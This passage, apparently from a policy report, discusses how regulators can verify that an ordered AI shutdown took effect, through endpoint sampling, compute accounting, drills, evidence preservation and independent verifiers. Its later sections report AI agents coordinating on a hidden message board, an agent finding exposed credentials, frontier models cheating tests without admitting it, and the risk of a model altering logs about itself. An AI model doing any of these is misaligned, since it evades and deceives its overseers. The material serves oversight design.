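The simplest check is to send each endpoint a harmless request and see whether it answers. An answer may come from a permitted fallback, in which case the regulator needs the operator's records or a fingerprinting test to identify the model. An error may only mean that the tester's credential has expired, while the model keeps serving everyone else. Testers can rule this out by using the same credential to call a model that the order doesn't cover.

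A company could also recognise the regulator's requests and block only those. Perez recalls that Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cheat emissions tests. Regulators can make their requests harder to recognise by testing through ordinary customer accounts, from several locations and at unannounced times.

Testing every endpoint may take too long, but a random sample can put an upper limit on how many are still active. Suppose a company lists 5,000 endpoints, and the regulator tests 300 at random and gets no answer from the model. If a share *p* of the listed endpoints were still active, the chance of missing all of them would be about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 1%. The regulator can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the listed endpoints, or 50, are still active. When no test gets an answer, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately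 the same limit, here 3/300.

The calculation assumes that a test always detects an active endpoint. If tests detect only 80% of active endpoints, the 300 tests are equivalent to 240 perfect ones and the limit rises to 1.25%. The regulator must also choose the sample, because the company could leave out endpoints it had failed to close.

A small share of endpoints can also account for a large share of use. If one endpoint handles a fifth of all requests, a random sample of 300 has only a 6% chance of including it. The regulator should test all the busiest endpoints and sample the rest.

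Even a perfect result says nothing about endpoints missing from the list. If the company forgot 40 endpoints, all 40 could still be running.

### Looking for copies that nobody listed

The regulator needs other evidence to find unlisted endpoints and internal use.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Server logs | Which model version handled each request | Some servers may keep no logs, or somebody may have edited them |
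| Billing records | Paid use after the deadline | Free and internal use may produce no charge |
| Measurements of computing use | How busy the chips are | Permitted work can keep the same chips busy |
| On-site inspection | What the inspected machines are running that day | The company may have moved the work elsewhere |
| Statements by cloud platforms | Which endpoints and accounts the platform closed | The platform may not know what customers run on rented machines |

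A regulator can check some of these sources against one another. If the server logs show no use of version 5.1 after noon but a customer's bill includes a charge for using it at 3 pm, one of the records is wrong. This works best when different companies keep the records, because two logs that the developer generates with the same software may have the same gap.

#### Accounting for every chip

It is difficult to prove that a developer isn't running a model somewhere in its own data centres. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that the operator account for all its computing by producing a verifiable receipt for each job. An inspector would then check that no job was forbidden and that the jobs added up to the data centre's full capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds a spot check, in which a data centre that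 both sides trust repeats some of the declared jobs to confirm that they took place.

Researchers proposed this accounting mainly to detect large training runs, which use so many chips that small gaps in the records don't matter. Inference is much easier to hide. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and the operator accounts for 95% of their working time. The missing 5% is equivalent to 500 chips running continuously. A model with a trillion weights can run on about 13 chips, so those 500 could run up to 38 copies.

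Electricity readings are even less precise. Shutting down one model may hardly change a building's consumption if the operator uses the same chips for other work. A drop in power drawn from the grid may also mean only that the site has switched to its generators, as in the two events that Colgan and colleagues cite.

#### Inspectors, suppliers and staff

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists several ways to find data centres that a company hasn't declared. Inspectors can check buildings for hidden rooms, suppliers of specialised equipment can disclose their sales, and news reports or social media posts may mention construction. Security cameras can help ensure that nobody moves the chips or tampers with the equipment that monitors them.

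The paper acknowledges that inspections work less well when developers spread training over many small clusters. The problem is worse for inference, because a copy that needs 13 chips can run in rented space in an ordinary data centre. Whistleblower programmes could still work in such cases, because an engineer may know about a forgotten test server that still runs the model and that an inspector might never find. A mandate should therefore protect staff who report this to the regulator.

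Cloud platforms can provide evidence from outside the developer, but how much it proves depends on the wording of their statements. The notice AWS posted on 12 June confirmed Anthropic's request to revoke access, but a regulator would also want to know when AWS finished the revocation and whether it failed in any region. The platform may also have an interest in the outcome. Amazon, for example, was a major investor in Anthropic.

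### Testing the stop before anyone needs it

If the shutdown mechanism is broken, checking it after an order has been issued is too late. Refineries and chemical plants have the same problem with the safety systems that Feldgoise and colleagues cite as a precedent for AI kill switches. A shut-off valve may not move for years, and if it has rusted open, nobody will notice until it fails to close.

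Engineers call the chance that a safety system won't work when needed its "probability of failure on demand". International standards sort rarely used safety functions into four levels. The lowest allows a failure probability between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, and the highest requires one between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

Plants find hidden faults by running regular "proof tests", which exercise the safety system and repair whatever fails. If hidden faults appear at a rate of λ a year and the tests are *T* years apart, a fault stays hidden for half the interval on average. When faults are rare, the average probability of failure on demand is therefore about

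λ*T* / 2.

If a shutdown mechanism develops one hidden fault every ten years and is tested yearly, the average chance that it will fail when needed is 0.1 × 1 / 2, or 5%. An AI developer changes its software much more often than a refinery changes its valves. If a change broke the shutdown mechanism about once a year, the developer would have to test it monthly to bring that chance down to about 4%.

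Successful drills alone are weak evidence of reliability. By the same arithmetic as for the endpoints, a developer would need about 300 drills without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. A year of perfect monthly drills would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as 22%. Developers should therefore test individual parts much more often, for example by checking daily that they can close a randomly chosen endpoint.

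They can also rehearse the whole procedure without interrupting customers. A developer could install a dummy version of a model wherever the real one runs, then order its staff and cloud partners to remove it. The exercise would reveal missing contacts and forgotten servers, although it wouldn't test how customers cope without the model.

#### What a drill should measure

Three measures would cover most of what a regulator needs to know about a drill:

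- **Time to stop:** the time from receiving the order until the last endpoint stops serving the model.
- **Share of endpoints reached:** the percentage of endpoints that stopped by the deadline.
- **Share of unaffected users wrongly cut off:** the percentage of users outside the order who lost access anyway.

Suppose a developer has an hour to remove version 5.1 from 1,000 endpoints. It clears 990 of them (99%) by the deadline but takes six hours in total to clear them all. It also mistakenly cuts off 300 of the 20,000 people using other versions (1.5%).

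Companies should report these measures together because the quickest way to stop a model is often to cut everyone off. Anthropic's cut-off in June took less than five hours, but it wrongly cut off 100% of unaffected users, because all American users of the two models lost access too.

OpenAI's new procedures suggest a target for part of the response time. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the training run or evaluation, so the pause should begin within an hour of detection. These rules cover internal work on OpenAI's own systems, and a deployed model with several cloud partners would probably take longer to stop.

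No developer or government appears to have published the results of a drill in 2025 or 2026 that shut down a deployed model. Some may have held drills privately, and NVIDIA's safety policy provides for them. OpenAI is investing in automated tests that simulate attacks on the barriers around its research systems. These tests would show whether an agent can get past the barriers, but not how quickly staff could stop it.

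The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would require companies to maintain a shutdown capability but would not require them to test it. CISA would have to publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days of enactment, and these could include drills. California's recommendations go further. The Governor describes the shutdown protocols that companies would need as "verified", which implies that they would have to be rehearsed.

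### What to preserve and when to restart

Stopping a system can destroy the evidence of what it did. When OpenAI's security team rebuilt Artifactory in July, it also wiped the message board the agents had been using. The leaders of the response didn't yet know the board existed. Copying a server before rebuilding it would preserve the evidence, but could delay an urgent stop.

The House bill's requirement to preserve weights and telemetry is a good start, but investigators would also need the model's standing instructions, a record of which credentials were active, and any messages between agents. Much of this material contains customers' private data, so a mandate should limit who can read it and for how long.

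Preserved weights can also be run again. After the July incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the main model involved. A regulator could require a similar quarantine and allow investigators to run the model only in isolation, with every session logged. Without these controls, the regulator couldn't distinguish an authorised investigation from secret internal use.

The events of July also show the danger of restarting too early. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations after repairing Artifactory, before the people in charge understood how the agents had been communicating. Two days after the agents regained internet access, one of them found exposed Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. It also kept its largest planned training run of this type on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

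Perez notes that the return of Fable 5 was similarly staged and depended on evidence. A reasonable rule would require the developer to:

1. explain what caused the incident
2. let somebody outside the company test the repair against the original problem
3. show that the shutdown mechanism still works
4. restore access in steps

The early steps have to be large enough to reveal a rare fault. If a model misbehaves in one conversation out of 10,000, a trial of 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of missing it. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 conversations without a failure.

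### Should independent verifiers check the company's records?

Except for test requests and reports from other companies, most of this evidence comes from the company under inspection. An inspector who asks for all logs of version 5.1 receives only the logs the company knows about and chooses to provide. The House bill leaves verification to the Secretary and doesn't provide for independent verifiers. Under the bill, freedom-of-information laws also don't apply to the non-public information that companies submit. This protects trade secrets but makes it harder for outsiders to check the Secretary's conclusions.

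Volkswagen's regulators only had to deal with cheating by the company's managers and engineers, but Perez warns that a capable AI system can also corrupt the evidence about its own behaviour. He cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which every frontier model tried to cheat and none reliably admitted it. Logs are therefore much better evidence if they are stored on a system that the model can't alter.

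Perez would give both regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to see the evidence. California's governor has already signed two bills that lay some of the groundwork. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that the state was also considering whether to place independent third parties inside frontier AI companies.

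In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed embedding evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, committed his company to such an arrangement the same day. A verifier who already works inside a company would know its systems before an emergency and could start checking within minutes, while an inspector who arrived after the order might spend the first day getting access.

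The July incident provides some evidence that outsiders can help. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour separately from OpenAI and published their own report on the same day as the company's. Early accounts had described a single system that went astray, but the two reports described hundreds of cooperating agents. However, OpenAI had agreed to the investigation, and a company hiding a violation might not.

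Using verifiers also has drawbacks. A verifier that the company chooses and pays may be lenient to keep the contract. Few people have the necessary skills, and many of them have worked for the developers or hope to. Each additional person with access to weights and logs is another target for thieves. A certificate could also give officials false confidence if the verifier checked only the servers the company pointed out.

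A regulator can reduce the first two problems by assigning verifiers itself, paying them from a levy on developers, and requiring a waiting period before they take a job at a company they have inspected. Verifiers rarely need a copy of the weights to check a shutdown, so restricting them to read-only access to logs and machine inventories would reduce the security risk. Verifiers should also report what they couldn't inspect.

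Verifiers are most useful for checking internal use. A regulator can test public endpoints from its own office and ask cloud platforms about their records, but it needs somebody inside the company to see which models a developer's engineers are running.
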